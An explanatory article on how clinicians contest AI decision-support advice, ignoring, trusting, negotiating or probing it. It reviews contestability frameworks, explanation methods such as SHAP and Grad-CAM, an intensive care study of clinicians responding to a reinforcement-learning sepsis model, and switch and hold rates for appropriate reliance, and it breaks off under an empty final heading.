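# How clinicians can contest AI advice: ignoring it, trusting it, or probing its explanations in borderline cases

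## What does it mean for a clinician to contest AI advice?

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient. Older systems apply rules written by experts, while many newer ones use models trained on patient records or medical images. The system usually recommends a diagnosis or an action, and the clinician remains responsible for the decision. Contesting the advice means questioning, correcting or rejecting it in a way that can make a difference.

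A doctor is treating a patient whose infection is getting worse. An AI system recommends a stronger antibiotic, but the doctor has doubts. *From chat to act*, an article on AI agents in rheumatology, describes a simple version of this case, in which the new drug conflicts with an allergy in the patient's record, so the clinician flags the suggestion and overrides it. If there were no allergy and the doctor only thought the current drug should be given another day, she could ignore the advice, accept it, or ask what in the record produced it and which alternatives came close.

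One proposal for medical AI is that a clinician should ignore advice that is irrelevant to her patient, trust advice when trust is appropriate, and draw out the system's reasons when the case is borderline. The wording echoes *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), a study of how intensive care clinicians worked with AI advice on sepsis. In that study, negotiating means accepting some parts of a recommendation while rejecting, changing or delaying others. Drawing out reasons, or probing, instead means examining the reasons, evidence and alternatives before deciding anything. The rule is awkward to apply because the clinician must first sort the case, and she may need some of the system's reasons to do that.

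### What there is to probe

In this field, an explanation is anything a system shows to account for its output. The most common kind is feature attribution, which scores how much each input, such as blood pressure, contributed to the output. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study with cardiovascular professionals, reports that health researchers use SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM most, and that they do so because these techniques are popular rather than because of any systematic comparison.

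SHAP uses a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payout among players. Suppose a model puts the average patient's risk of sepsis at 10%. For one patient, the estimate is 20% given only her lactate, a blood marker that rises when tissues lack oxygen, 16% given only her blood pressure, and 30% given both. Lactate adds 10 points if it enters first and 14 if it enters after blood pressure, so its score is the average, 12. The same calculation gives blood pressure a score of 8, and the two scores add up to the 20 points that separate this patient from the average one. With dozens of inputs, the software usually approximates the scores. LIME produces a similar display by a different method. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) describes it as fitting a simple, readable model to the complex model's behaviour around a single prediction.

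For images, the usual explanation is a heatmap. Grad-CAM, the standard method, measures how strongly a neural network's output depends on activity in its last convolutional layer, a late stage of processing that still preserves position in the image, and then colours the regions that mattered most. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* covered 127 studies. Only 47 described any explanation method, and 31 of those used Grad-CAM. A bright patch over a lesion shows that the region influenced the model's output but not which property of the lesion mattered, a limit that *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* notes for attribution methods generally.

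A system can also show similar cases. It computes a distance between this patient and the patients in its database, retrieves the nearest ones and displays their diagnoses or outcomes. Two of the oral cancer studies used this kind of case-based reasoning.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would reverse the model's output, or shows how far a given change would move the output. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) showed clinicians statements of the form "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%." Such a statement describes the model's prediction, though it is easy to read as a promise about the patient. The model learned correlations, so the patient's real risk may respond differently.

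Written rationales are the newest kind of explanation and the hardest to classify. A language model can describe the scores computed by a separate attribution method, or it can write reasons without any access to the workings of the model that made the prediction. *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (2026), a study of shopping recommendations, draws this distinction, which matters at least as much in a clinic because the two kinds of text can look identical on screen. A similar problem arises when a language model explains its own prediction. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) cites earlier findings that such rationales are often plausible but do not necessarily reflect the model's internal reasoning.

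### Where the idea of contestability comes from

A system is contestable when it and its setting let people question, correct or reject its output with effect. An early source is a 2017 paper by Hirsch and colleagues on a machine-learning tool that assessed and trained psychotherapists. *Shaping Our Tools*, by Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan, sets out the design principles that came from it. Developers should release the tool in phases to expert users and use their feedback to improve its accuracy. Users should be able to trace a summary score back to the underlying data, ask questions and record disagreement, so that harmful patterns can be found. Hirsch and colleagues worried that managers would use the scores crudely against therapists, who were both the tool's expert users and the people it assessed.

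Kluttz and colleagues extended the idea to the professions in general, with lawyers who use software to sort documents in litigation as their main example. When software ran on hand-written rules, they argue, an expert could read the rules and object to one of them. With an opaque learned model, she has to guess at the reasoning from inputs and outputs, and the model's behaviour may change from case to case and over time. Disclosing the model's features doesn't solve this, since a doctor would learn almost nothing from a list of all 500 features behind a breast cancer score. Explanation helps more, but they object that designers and policymakers mostly treat it as a static display, so professionals who disagree have to use a separate exception procedure or an appeal. They want professionals to be able to challenge the system inside the tool while using it, and they want the system to learn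 from those challenges. They also concede that contestable design is "a research agenda, not a suite of settled techniques".

Patients entered the discussion with Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*. Their starting point is that a bare right to say "I disagree" is empty, and that a patient can contest a diagnosis effectively only if she can get certain information. They list thirteen items along four dimensions:

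- **Data:** the types of personal data behind the diagnosis, and their sources.
- **Bias:** the data that trained the system, who labelled them, and what tests for bias took place.
- **Performance:** how well the system performs, how anyone established that, the key indicators for this diagnosis, the alternatives with their probabilities, and the conditions that would lead to a second look.
- **Division of labour:** the part the AI played, the part health professionals played, and who carries responsibility.

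Ploug and Holm wrote this list for patients and distinguish it from the work on expert users. But the doctor with the antibiotic would want several of the same things, especially the key indicators, the alternatives and the findings that would change the answer. None of these requires a full account of how the model works, and Ploug and Holm likewise call contestability a weaker demand than some proposed standards of explainability.

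Alfrink and colleagues (2023) then gathered the literature into a deliberately broad design framework with five system features and six development practices. Interactive control over a decision is mainly for the professional who runs the system, while requests for human review are for the person affected by the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability much more narrowly, as information that a layperson can use to demand that a decision be revoked, and assumes for simplicity that no human made the decision. By that definition, the doctor in the example is not contesting anything, because she makes the decision herself.

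The broader usage suits clinical work better. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, define it formally with two conditions. The first, on explanations, is that every decision must come with an explanation that lets each person concerned, given their actual abilities, take some step to challenge it. The second, on the system, is that a challenge must be able to succeed, either by correcting the decision or by changing the system through a model update, a data revision or an audit. Even a perfectly clear SHAP chart would fail the second condition if clinicians had no way to respond to it. Moreira and colleagues also propose a score between 0 and 1 for how contestable a system is. One component of the score gives a system no points if nobody can contest it, one if only experts can, and two if access is broad, so a tool that only clinicians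 can contest gets half the points on that component.

### Contesting, appealing and overriding

Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Designing for Contestation*, distinguish designing for expert users from designing for the people affected by a decision. Designing for *contestability* lets experts explore a system and give it feedback to improve decisions. Designing for *contestation* lets people subject to a decision appeal against it, even if they never use the software. A clinician typically contests a recommendation before it becomes a decision, whereas a patient appeals afterwards. In *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, patients may question an AI-mediated recommendation and obtain human review, while clinicians need the power to review, intervene and override.

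A clinician overrides a recommendation by deciding to act against it. An override can be quick and entirely correct, as with the allergy, but it may leave the system unchanged. A clinician who contests a recommendation asks for the reasons behind it, and this may change the output or the system. The clinician may also end up agreeing, as when the doctor checks the evidence and finds that the stronger antibiotic was right. A hospital that counts overrides will therefore miss some contesting and include some plain dismissals.

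Whether dismissing AI advice leads to anything more depends largely on the organisation. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* discusses TREWS, an early warning system for sepsis. Each alert that a clinician dismissed was a disagreement that could be recorded, but the dismissals had consequences for the institution only where someone measured and reviewed the pattern.

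Software can shorten that path. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) presents ArgEval, a system that draws its treatment recommendations from a shared set of scored arguments. In one case study, the researchers started with poor recommendations for a single patient. They slightly changed the scores for one radiotherapy option and clarified the descriptions of two parameters relevant to surgery. The recommendations for that patient then matched the reference answers, and performance across the whole test improved substantially. This is one demonstration, on a version the researchers picked for its middling performance, and they had the reference answers to guide them. A doctor on a ward has no such answers, and her mistaken correction would affect recommendations for other patients just as easily.

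Some grounds for contesting AI advice are stronger than others. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, studied the position of people refused a loan or accused of cheating, but their reasoning also applies to medicine. An explanation may conflict with common sense, for example because a worse blood result lowers the estimated risk. If common sense is right, they argue, the conflict shows that the model makes an error somewhere among similar cases, but not that its output for this patient is wrong. Stronger grounds are an incorrect input, such as a mistyped potassium value; evidence the system didn't take into account that would overturn the result, such as an allergy that was never entered; and a conflicting prediction from another model with equally good support, such as a second validated tool that gives the opposite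 answer. A doctor can often find the first two without an explanation, provided she can see the system's inputs.

Researchers have begun to ask clinicians whether AI systems give them such grounds. In *CHORAL* (2026), clinicians compared a single AI agent with a multi-agent system that interprets mental health from data patients generate themselves. They rated how well each helped them find grounds for a challenge, giving the single agent an average of 4.45 and the multi-agent system 5.07. One participant liked having "something concrete to challenge", such as an interpretation too strong for the evidence. These ratings measure how supported the clinicians felt, and clinicians who feel well supported can still challenge the wrong thing.

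### Trust and the experience of contesting

Some evidence suggests that clinicians come to trust a tool by contesting it. For *Rethinking the Role of AI with Physicians in Oncology*, Verma, Mlynar and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven of the ten physicians they invited at Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland. The seven worked in radiology, nuclear medicine, medical oncology and radiation oncology. Their experience ranged from five to more than twenty years, and all also did research. Verma and colleagues concluded that these physicians' trust depended less on a general acceptance of AI than on their "contestable experiences" with it.

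In the interviews, contesting AI advice meant little more than comparing it with one's own analysis, which two of the physicians said they needed to do to be comfortable with an AI system. One of them had less confidence in black boxes because he could not easily follow how they got from raw data to an outcome. The other, a professor of radiology, had believed in a contrast imaging technique for breast cancer until she tried it in Asia, where the results from European patients did not carry over. Several interviewees complained that algorithms change faster than anyone can validate them.

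It is plausible that contesting AI advice produces trust, but seven interviews at one hospital cannot show it. Nobody measured trust or watched these physicians disagree with a system, and they were hardly typical, since they were researchers who knew AI well. Verma and colleagues do not dwell on one consequence of the finding, which is that comparing the AI's result with one's own works only for a clinician who has a result and some confidence in it, and in a borderline case she may have neither.

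### Three meanings of "borderline"

The proposal reserves probing for borderline cases, and the word covers three situations that need not occur together.

**The model is near its decision threshold.** Many systems turn an estimated probability into a yes or a no. Freiesleben and colleagues write the output as 1 if p̂(x) > τ and 0 otherwise, where p̂(x) is the model's estimate for a person with features x and τ is the threshold. A sepsis alert with τ at 30% would fire for a patient at 31% but not for one at 29%, even if the two were clinically indistinguishable. Choosing τ also means choosing how many false alarms to accept for each missed case. One of the Lausanne physicians used published cut-off values in his own diagnoses but warned that they often come from very specific situations and do not apply to every patient he sees.

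**The clinician is unsure.** A junior doctor cannot tell whether a shadow on a chest X-ray is pneumonia or an old scar, but the model gives a 95% probability of pneumonia. The case is borderline only because she is unsure, and a senior radiologist might not be.

**In some cases, nobody knows which treatment is best.** When a patient with sepsis still has low blood pressure after intravenous fluids, the team can give more fluid or start a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that for such choices the evidence is often thin or the experts disagree. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* raises the objection that sepsis resuscitation has no ground truth. A model may still rank one option far above the other, and an experienced doctor may also feel certain.

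What a clinician should ask for depends on which of these situations she faces. Near a threshold, it helps to check the inputs, since a small error in one of them could flip the output. If she is unsure, she needs evidence she can judge for herself, or a colleague to consult. Where no option is clearly best, it helps to ask what the system's objective is. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* counts this as part of contestability because, given the same clinical facts, a system prompted from an insurer's perspective may favour different outcomes from one prompted from a patient's.

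Clinicians do not seem to question AI advice only in uncertain cases. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study with clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics, reports that they challenged the AI hardest when decision boundaries were blurred or when missing a sign would have had unacceptably serious consequences. High stakes can justify a second look even when a case is far from any threshold and the doctor and model fully agree, for example because a mistake would kill the patient. Under the threefold proposal as it stands, the doctor would trust the advice in such a case.

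## What did intensive care clinicians do when an AI advised them on treatment?

Sivaraman and colleagues gave 24 intensive care clinicians AI advice on treating sepsis and asked them to think aloud as they decided. Most earlier studies had used diagnostic systems, where researchers can score each decision against a known or expert-agreed answer. Sepsis treatment has no such answer, so the researchers could observe what the clinicians did with the advice but could not score their decisions.

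### Fluids, vasopressors or both

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure often falls, and the organs get too little blood. While antibiotics treat the infection, the team can raise the pressure with intravenous fluid, which increases blood volume, or with a vasopressor, which narrows the vessels. But excess fluid leaks into the lungs and other tissues, and a high dose of vasopressor can severely reduce blood flow to the fingers or the gut.

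In the traditional approach described in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, give fluid until it stops helping (usually at least 30 mL per kilogram of body weight, or about two litres for a 70 kg patient), and add a vasopressor if the shock persists. Doctors now doubt that one target suits every patient, and they disagree about how to balance fluid and vasopressors. Some evidence favours starting vasopressors earlier.

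It's hard to tell from hospital records which treatment is better, because they don't show how a patient would have fared on the one she didn't receive. Doctors also treat sicker patients more aggressively, so a simple comparison of survival can make a useful treatment look dangerous. And each dose changes the patient's condition, which changes the best choice a few hours later.

### How the AI Clinician arrives at a recommendation

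The advice came from the AI Clinician, a model that researchers at Imperial College London published in 2018. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program works out which actions bring the most reward over a whole sequence of steps. Since it could not experiment on patients, it learned from records of what doctors had already done. Sivaraman and colleagues rebuilt it with data on 18,143 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive care admissions. The method has five steps:

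1. Divide each patient's stay into four-hour intervals, and collect the vital signs, laboratory results and treatments for each one.
2. Sort the intervals into 750 groups with similar measurements, using a clustering algorithm. Each group is a "state". The model treats all patients in a state alike and keeps no memory of how they got there.
3. Divide fluid doses into five levels and vasopressor doses into five levels, which gives 25 possible actions.
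4. Estimate from the records where each action tends to lead. Survival earns a reward and death a penalty.
5. Start with any rule for choosing actions, calculate its expected reward, switch to a better action wherever one exists, and repeat until no switch helps. This is called policy iteration, and the final rule is the model's policy.

Let V(s) be the value of a state, meaning the average reward the model expects from there if it keeps choosing well. Leaving aside any discount for later rewards, the value of action a in state s is

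Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the estimated probability that the action leads to state s′. Suppose extra fluid leads half the time to a state worth 60 and half the time to one worth 80. Its value is 70. If a vasopressor leads to the better state 90% of the time and otherwise to one worth 40, its value is 76, and the model recommends the vasopressor. Sivaraman and colleagues noticed that the real model often gave several actions similar values. A one-line recommendation looks the same whether the winner leads by 6 points or by 60.

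The rebuilt model scored 83.8 on a scale from −100 to 100, in line with the original. This score is an estimate because nobody had treated patients by following its policy. The researchers averaged the outcomes of recorded patients, giving more weight to those whose doctors happened to act as the model would have. Critics have argued that this kind of evaluation can be biased. According to *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, the 2018 model advised less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave, and patients survived most often when their doses were close to its advice. This evidence is encouraging but weak, since doctors may depart furthest from any standard dose in the patients who are hardest to save.

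### Four patients and four displays

The participants worked for one large academic hospital system in the eastern United States. Fifteen were attending physicians, the most senior clinicians in the unit. Six were advanced practice providers, who are generally less senior but make treatment decisions independently, and three were fellows, doctors still training in critical care. In a video call of 20 to 50 minutes, each participant reviewed four de-identified cases of real patients. For fluids and for vasopressors, the clinician could start or increase the treatment, stop or reduce it, or leave it unchanged.

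Each participant saw the patients in random order, but the four displays always came in the same order. The first patient came with no AI advice, and the second with a text recommendation. For the third, the researchers added a SHAP chart of the five variables that contributed most to the model's assessment of the patient. The fourth display was a bar chart ranking five possible treatments by the model's score, with colours showing how often past clinicians had chosen each one.

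The researchers picked moments when the model's advice differed from what clinicians had most often done for patients in the same state. They also recorded what each patient's own clinicians had done and what most attendings in the experiment chose without AI.

| Patient | AI's recommendation | Most attendings, without AI | Actual treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 76, ventilated, low blood pressure | Same fluids, more vasopressor | More fluids, same vasopressor | More fluids, same vasopressor |
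| Woman, 39, diabetes and poor kidney function | More of both | More fluids, same vasopressor | More fluids, same vasopressor |
| Man, 74, heart failure, ventilated, on high-dose vasopressor | More fluids, less vasopressor | More fluids, less vasopressor | More fluids, less vasopressor |
| Woman, 63, low blood pressure after earlier fluids and vasopressor | More fluids, same vasopressor | More fluids, same vasopressor | Same fluids, more vasopressor |

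Although the researchers had looked for disagreement, the AI agreed with most of the attendings on the last two patients. This affects how to interpret the main results.

### The decisions hardly moved

Clinicians chose the same as the AI on both treatments about 42% of the time when they had its advice, whichever display they saw, and 33% of the time without it. Full agreement with the attendings' majority choice fell from 63% without AI to 50% with it.

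The second comparison probably overstates the change. The researchers defined the majority by the attendings' own choices in the no-AI display, and those choices make up 15 of the 24 decisions behind the 63%. Doctors will tend to agree with a majority that their own votes helped define. Each attending also judged only one patient without AI, so each "majority" comes from about four people's choices.

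Of the 72 decisions made with AI advice, about 30 fully matched the AI's recommendation, and only 6 of these differed from what most attendings chose. The other 24 or so must therefore concern the two patients on whom the AI and the majority of attendings agreed. For the two patients on whom they disagreed, clinicians adopted the AI's whole recommendation about one time in six. So clinicians mostly followed the AI when most of their senior colleagues would have made the same choice without it.

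A choice between more, less and the same can hide smaller effects, because a doctor can move well towards a recommendation and still count as disagreeing with it. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to enter exact doses for sepsis patients, sometimes with advice from the same AI Clinician. The advice shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 mL per hour, compared with what doctors chose for the same patients without it. It also shifted vasopressor doses, and adding feature attribution made little difference to either shift. When the advice was higher than the usual dose, prescriptions varied more between doctors, which would happen if some moved towards the advice and others did not.

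In the sepsis experiment, clinicians' opinions of the AI changed more than their treatment decisions. They rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it showed feature attribution than when it showed text alone, and said it increased their confidence more. But Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between how useful doctors rated explanations and how closely they followed the accompanying advice, so a higher rating is poor evidence that a decision changed.

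Clinicians also rated cases 1.08 points more difficult with the ranked alternatives than with no AI. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the displays prompted clinicians to consider more factors. One attending had assumed that the advice reflected central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, but found that the chart featured blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys clear. The attending then tried to guess where the recommendation had come from. Because every clinician saw the no-AI display first and the ranked alternatives last, tiredness or growing doubts about the tool could also have made the final case feel harder.

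### Who ignored, who trusted and who negotiated

Because the averages reveal little about individuals, the researchers coded the transcripts, grouped participants who had behaved alike, and found four patterns. Sivaraman explains in Healthcare in Europe's *Assistance of AI in the decision-making process of clinicians in intensive care* (2023) that the team had expected clinicians either to hand over the decision or to ignore the AI completely.

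| Group | People | Decisions with AI advice | Decisions the AI did not influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 21 | 21 |
| Negotiate | 12 | 36 | 18 |
| Consider | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Trust | 2 | 6 | 0 |

The seven clinicians in the "ignore" group usually had a firm plan from their first look at the patient. In three decisions they did not mention the recommendation, and when they did discuss it, they tended to criticise it and stick to their own assessment. The advice still affected some of them. One attending said it had made them think harder about vasopressors, where they would normally have given fluid "and not thought about it". The attending's decision did not change, but the doubt took time and attention.

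**Negotiate.** These twelve often accepted a recommendation only in part. They rated the AI's usefulness at 4.6 on average, against 2.8 for everyone else.

Three people showed the **consider** pattern, accepting or rejecting the whole recommendation depending on how sure they were. One attending, ambivalent about a patient with slightly low blood pressure, followed the AI's recommendation. For another patient, the same attending immediately rejected the AI's recommended dose of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor.

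**Trust.** Two attendings accepted at least part of every recommendation, a pattern the paper's introduction calls "rely". They often stressed that the AI used objective data. One of them looked at the ranked alternatives, took a higher score to mean that patients had done better, and went with the higher score. The score was actually the model's estimate, with the uncertainty described above.

Half of the clinicians negotiated, but the AI had no visible influence on 45 of the 72 decisions. Even negotiators ignored it half the time. The labels don't fit everyone neatly, since the paper cites three participants as examples of both ignoring and negotiating. The patterns did not appear to follow seniority. Both members of the Trust group were attendings, but so were five of the seven clinicians who ignored the AI.

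### How negotiators took a recommendation apart

The most common way to split a recommendation was by treatment. In 14 of their 36 decisions, negotiators agreed with the AI about fluids or about vasopressors but not both. One advanced practice provider first accepted advice to start a vasopressor, then noticed in the record that the patient had received no fluid and decided to add a little. The transcripts are better evidence of this splitting than the counts, because a partial match can easily be a coincidence. Clinicians who had seen no advice matched the AI on at least one treatment about as often as those who had.

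Negotiators discussed the recommended dose in 12 of the 36 decisions and usually rejected it. One attending was glad to leave the exact amount of fluid to the AI once its overall plan matched the attending's own, because that meant one less decision to make. More often the amounts seemed absurdly small. An attending compared the third of the model's five fluid levels, 75 mL over four hours, to "sprinkling water on her". The traditional approach would give a 70 kg patient two litres. The third level was so low because the five levels were set so that each covered a similar share of the recorded intervals, and most intervals involved little fluid.

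Other clinicians changed the timing of treatment. When a recommendation included a small dose of norepinephrine, one attending preferred to give fluid first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the patient's blood pressure did not respond. The model could not recommend this sequence because it gave one recommendation for each four-hour interval. Several clinicians said they would not commit to a risky treatment for that long without checking on the patient.

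Some of this negotiation was therefore clinicians correcting for flaws in the model's design. A model with realistic doses and shorter intervals would give them less to reject, and some of the Negotiate group might then fit better in another group.

An attending with five to ten years of intensive care experience gave the fullest account of a single decision. The patient's blood pressure was low and falling, and she had already been on a vasopressor, which fits the 63-year-old woman in the table. The attending first planned to restart it. The bar chart then showed that very few past clinicians had done this for similar patients. The attending reasoned that the patient needed "something modestly aggressive", decided that fluid would meet that need, and dropped the vasopressor from the plan.

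Past clinicians' behaviour seems to have influenced this attending at least as much as the model's score did, but the chart combined the two, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Other participants disliked seeing what their peers had done and worried that it would steer novices towards common mistakes. If the patient was the 63-year-old, the team that treated her did what the attending had first wanted to do, though nobody knows which choice was better for her.

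Negotiators also weighed urgency and were more willing to accept advice they disagreed with when the patient seemed stable. One fellow would have tried fluid first but was comfortable with the AI's recommendation of a vasopressor because the choice was "a coin toss anyway". The ambivalent attending in the Consider group did much the same. When uncertain, both let the AI decide rather than asking for more reasons.

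### What the clinicians could not find out

When clinicians did look for the reasons behind a recommendation, they often could not find them in the feature attribution chart. The AI Clinician assigns the patient to one of 750 states, then looks up the best action for that state. The researchers applied SHAP only to the first stage, by training a separate classifier for each state to predict which patients belonged to it. The chart could therefore show that a low blood urea nitrogen had helped to place a patient in her state, but not why that state called for fluids. One attending asked why, found no answer in the chart, and went against the AI. The researchers acknowledge this limit. Because of it, the experiment was not a fair test of fuller explanations.

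Eleven participants wanted to examine the patient. They mentioned bedside ultrasound and the leg raise, in which lifting the patient's legs sends blood back towards the heart and shows whether more fluid is likely to help. One attending would have used both to settle a disagreement with the AI over how much fluid to give. The AI had no access to such evidence, and during the experiment the participants didn't either, because they had only charts and a short description of each patient. On a ward, a two-minute examination might have settled some of the disagreements.

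Eight clinicians expected the AI to follow the standard order of fluids before vasopressors, and several lost confidence when it did not. Comparing advice with standard practice is a sensible way to catch an error-prone tool's mistakes, but if the tool is meant to improve on current practice, clinicians would also reject its most valuable advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* calls this a "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which the AI's advice is better on average but sometimes wrong for a particular patient, and the clinician has no context for telling when it is wrong.

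### Is negotiation better than accepting or rejecting?

Sivaraman and colleagues think negotiation comes closest to appropriate reliance for decisions like these. Clinicians who negotiated saw a range of plausible next steps, and they could override part of a recommendation when they knew something specific about the patient. But the researchers note that different clinicians may treat the same patient less consistently, because each has to work out which parts of the advice to believe.

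The argument is reasonable, but the experiment does not test it. The decisions did not affect any patient's treatment, and there was no known right answer, so the researchers could not tell whether the negotiators chose better than the people who ignored the AI. The negotiators' higher usefulness ratings don't show that they chose better, since people who found the AI more useful would use more of it.

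The model's design also gives a reason for caution about following only part of its advice. It assigns a value to each combination of fluid and vasopressor doses, assuming that later treatment also follows its policy. A clinician who accepts the recommended vasopressor dose but doubles the fluid has chosen a different combination, whose estimated value may be higher or lower than that of her original plan. If she waits two hours, she has chosen something the model never evaluated. Departing from the recommendation may still save the patient if the model is wrong.

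The sample also limits the conclusions. The researchers focused on detailed think-aloud data and acknowledge that they had too few participants to test some differences in concordance statistically. The four groups are based on three AI-assisted decisions per person, and the smallest group has two members. All participants worked in a leading academic system, where they had probably encountered more AI tools and clinical protocols than most clinicians. The experiment shows that skilled clinicians sometimes use only parts of AI advice, but it cannot show how common this is elsewhere.

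### From a description to a proposal

Kluttz and colleagues had already called for clinical decision support that professionals can challenge as they use it. Sivaraman and colleagues added a description of clinicians doing something like this with a real model, even though nobody had designed the tool for it. Later writers have picked out different parts of that behaviour as things clinicians ought to be able to do.

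Ignoring AI advice is the simplest response to defend, because the advice may be wrong. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support for time-critical medical events, participants liked clear recommendations but stressed that they must be able to ignore any they judged inaccurate. One said that machines make fewer mistakes than people "but they can still be wrong".

Because clinicians sometimes accept only part of a recommendation, researchers have proposed changes to what systems record. Sivaraman and colleagues asked for measures of partial or delayed reliance, because a count of accepted and rejected recommendations would miss most of what they saw. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes that clinical systems record whether a clinician accepted, modified or rejected each recommendation. A modification shows how far and in which direction the clinician departed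 from the advice, for example by halving the recommended vasopressor dose. *Negotiative Alignment* goes further, proposing that clinicians grade the errors in AI-written chest X-ray reports by severity, keep the useful parts, and feed the grades back into the model. It outlines a proof of concept but has no final results.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* argues that a system should let clinicians probe the data behind a prediction. It reports that the 16 clinicians in its study built trust by checking the AI's reasoning against their own. They could follow a patient's risk over time and open the data behind each risk factor. Senior clinicians examined the data more actively and used it to challenge the AI, while junior clinicians used the system mainly to structure their own analysis. Seniority did not seem to matter in the sepsis experiment,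 but both samples are small and the tools were quite different.

*CHORAL* states that clinicians should be able to inspect a system's rationale, and contest it if necessary, when its interpretation differs from their own. This standard depends on disagreement rather than on whether the case is borderline. A doctor may disagree with the AI about a patient whose treatment seems obvious to her, or agree with it about one whose treatment is a close call.

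*Motion2Meaning* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2025) describes software that estimates the severity of Parkinson's disease from a patient's walk and lets clinicians challenge the result. A clinician who disagrees chooses a type of objection: the input data are wrong, the result conflicts with clinical knowledge, or the evidence highlighted by the explanation does not support the result. A language model then writes a new justification, and the clinician accepts the result or overrides it. Nguyen and colleagues call this exchange a negotiation, but it is closer to what this field calls probing, and it ends in the yes-or-no choice that the sepsis clinicians often avoided.

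The rule of ignoring, trusting or probing AI advice tells a clinician to change her response from case to case, which differs from how clinicians behaved in the sepsis experiment. Sivaraman and colleagues sorted them by how they responded across several cases and found that even negotiators tended to bring a fixed level of trust or scepticism to the AI, rarely adjusting it to the type of patient. The seven who ignored the AI did so because they were sure of themselves, whether or not the advice was relevant, and the two who trusted it had no good way to tell when trust was appropriate. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a later study by the same group, clinicians' agreement with the AI again ranged from confirming a plan they already had to adopting the AI's plan when they had none.

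Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that developers should work with medical experts to test a model's advice, rather than count on users to learn where the model is reliable. They could extract particular recommendations, such as earlier vasopressors for one type of sepsis patient, test each one separately, and introduce those that pass in stages. Much of the work of separating reliable advice from unreliable advice would then happen before clinicians saw it. Until someone does that work, clinicians have to judge for themselves which recommendations to trust.

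## Can clinicians tell which advice to ignore and which to trust?

Clinicians can safely ignore wrong advice and trust right advice, but they usually don't know which they have been given. Dismissing a correct melanoma warning harms the patient as much as accepting a false all-clear. The rule of ignoring, trusting or probing therefore depends on clinicians' ability to tell right advice from wrong. Researchers can measure that ability only where they know the right answer, so most of the evidence comes from diagnosis or from experiments with deliberately planted mistakes.

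### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and keeping one's own judgement when the advice is wrong. To measure this, researchers record a clinician's answer before and after she sees the advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) did this with dermatologists, using two rates that Schemmer and colleagues had proposed.

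Two rates measure how well a clinician tells good AI advice from bad. The switch rate is how often she changes to the right answer when she was wrong and the AI was right. The hold rate is how often she keeps her answer when she was right and the AI was wrong. A low switch rate means under-reliance, because she is rejecting correct advice. A low hold rate means over-reliance, and the usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it.

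Suppose a clinician and an AI each diagnose the same 100 patients. She then sees the AI's answers and can change her own.

| Who was right at first | Cases | Clinician right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 |
| Only the clinician | 10 | 7 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 12 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 79 |

Her switch rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and her hold rate is 7 out of 10, or 70%. Writing s for the switch rate and h for the hold rate, her final score is

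both right + s × (only the AI right) + h × (only the clinician right) = 60 + 12 + 7 = 79.

The formula assumes that a clinician never abandons a correct answer that the AI agrees with, and never finds the right answer when she and the AI were both wrong. Both events are rare in practice.

Alone, she would have had 70 right answers. With the AI, she corrected 12 mistakes and made 3 new ones, which brought her to 79. Part of that gain came from the AI being more accurate than she is. She deferred to the AI in 15 of the 30 cases in which only one of them was right, and if she had picked those 15 at random, she could have expected 75 right answers. The other four came from her ability to tell good advice from bad.

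The AI alone would have had 80 right answers, one more than the two together. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* argues that when AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it generally also beats the combination. In the example, however, the clinician would have finished with 81 right answers if she had held in 9 of the 10 cases instead of 7. The totals also count all mistakes alike, although a missed melanoma can kill and an unnecessary biopsy usually leaves only a small scar. A clinician with 79 right answers could therefore do her patients more good than an AI with 80.

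### Experts who followed wrong advice

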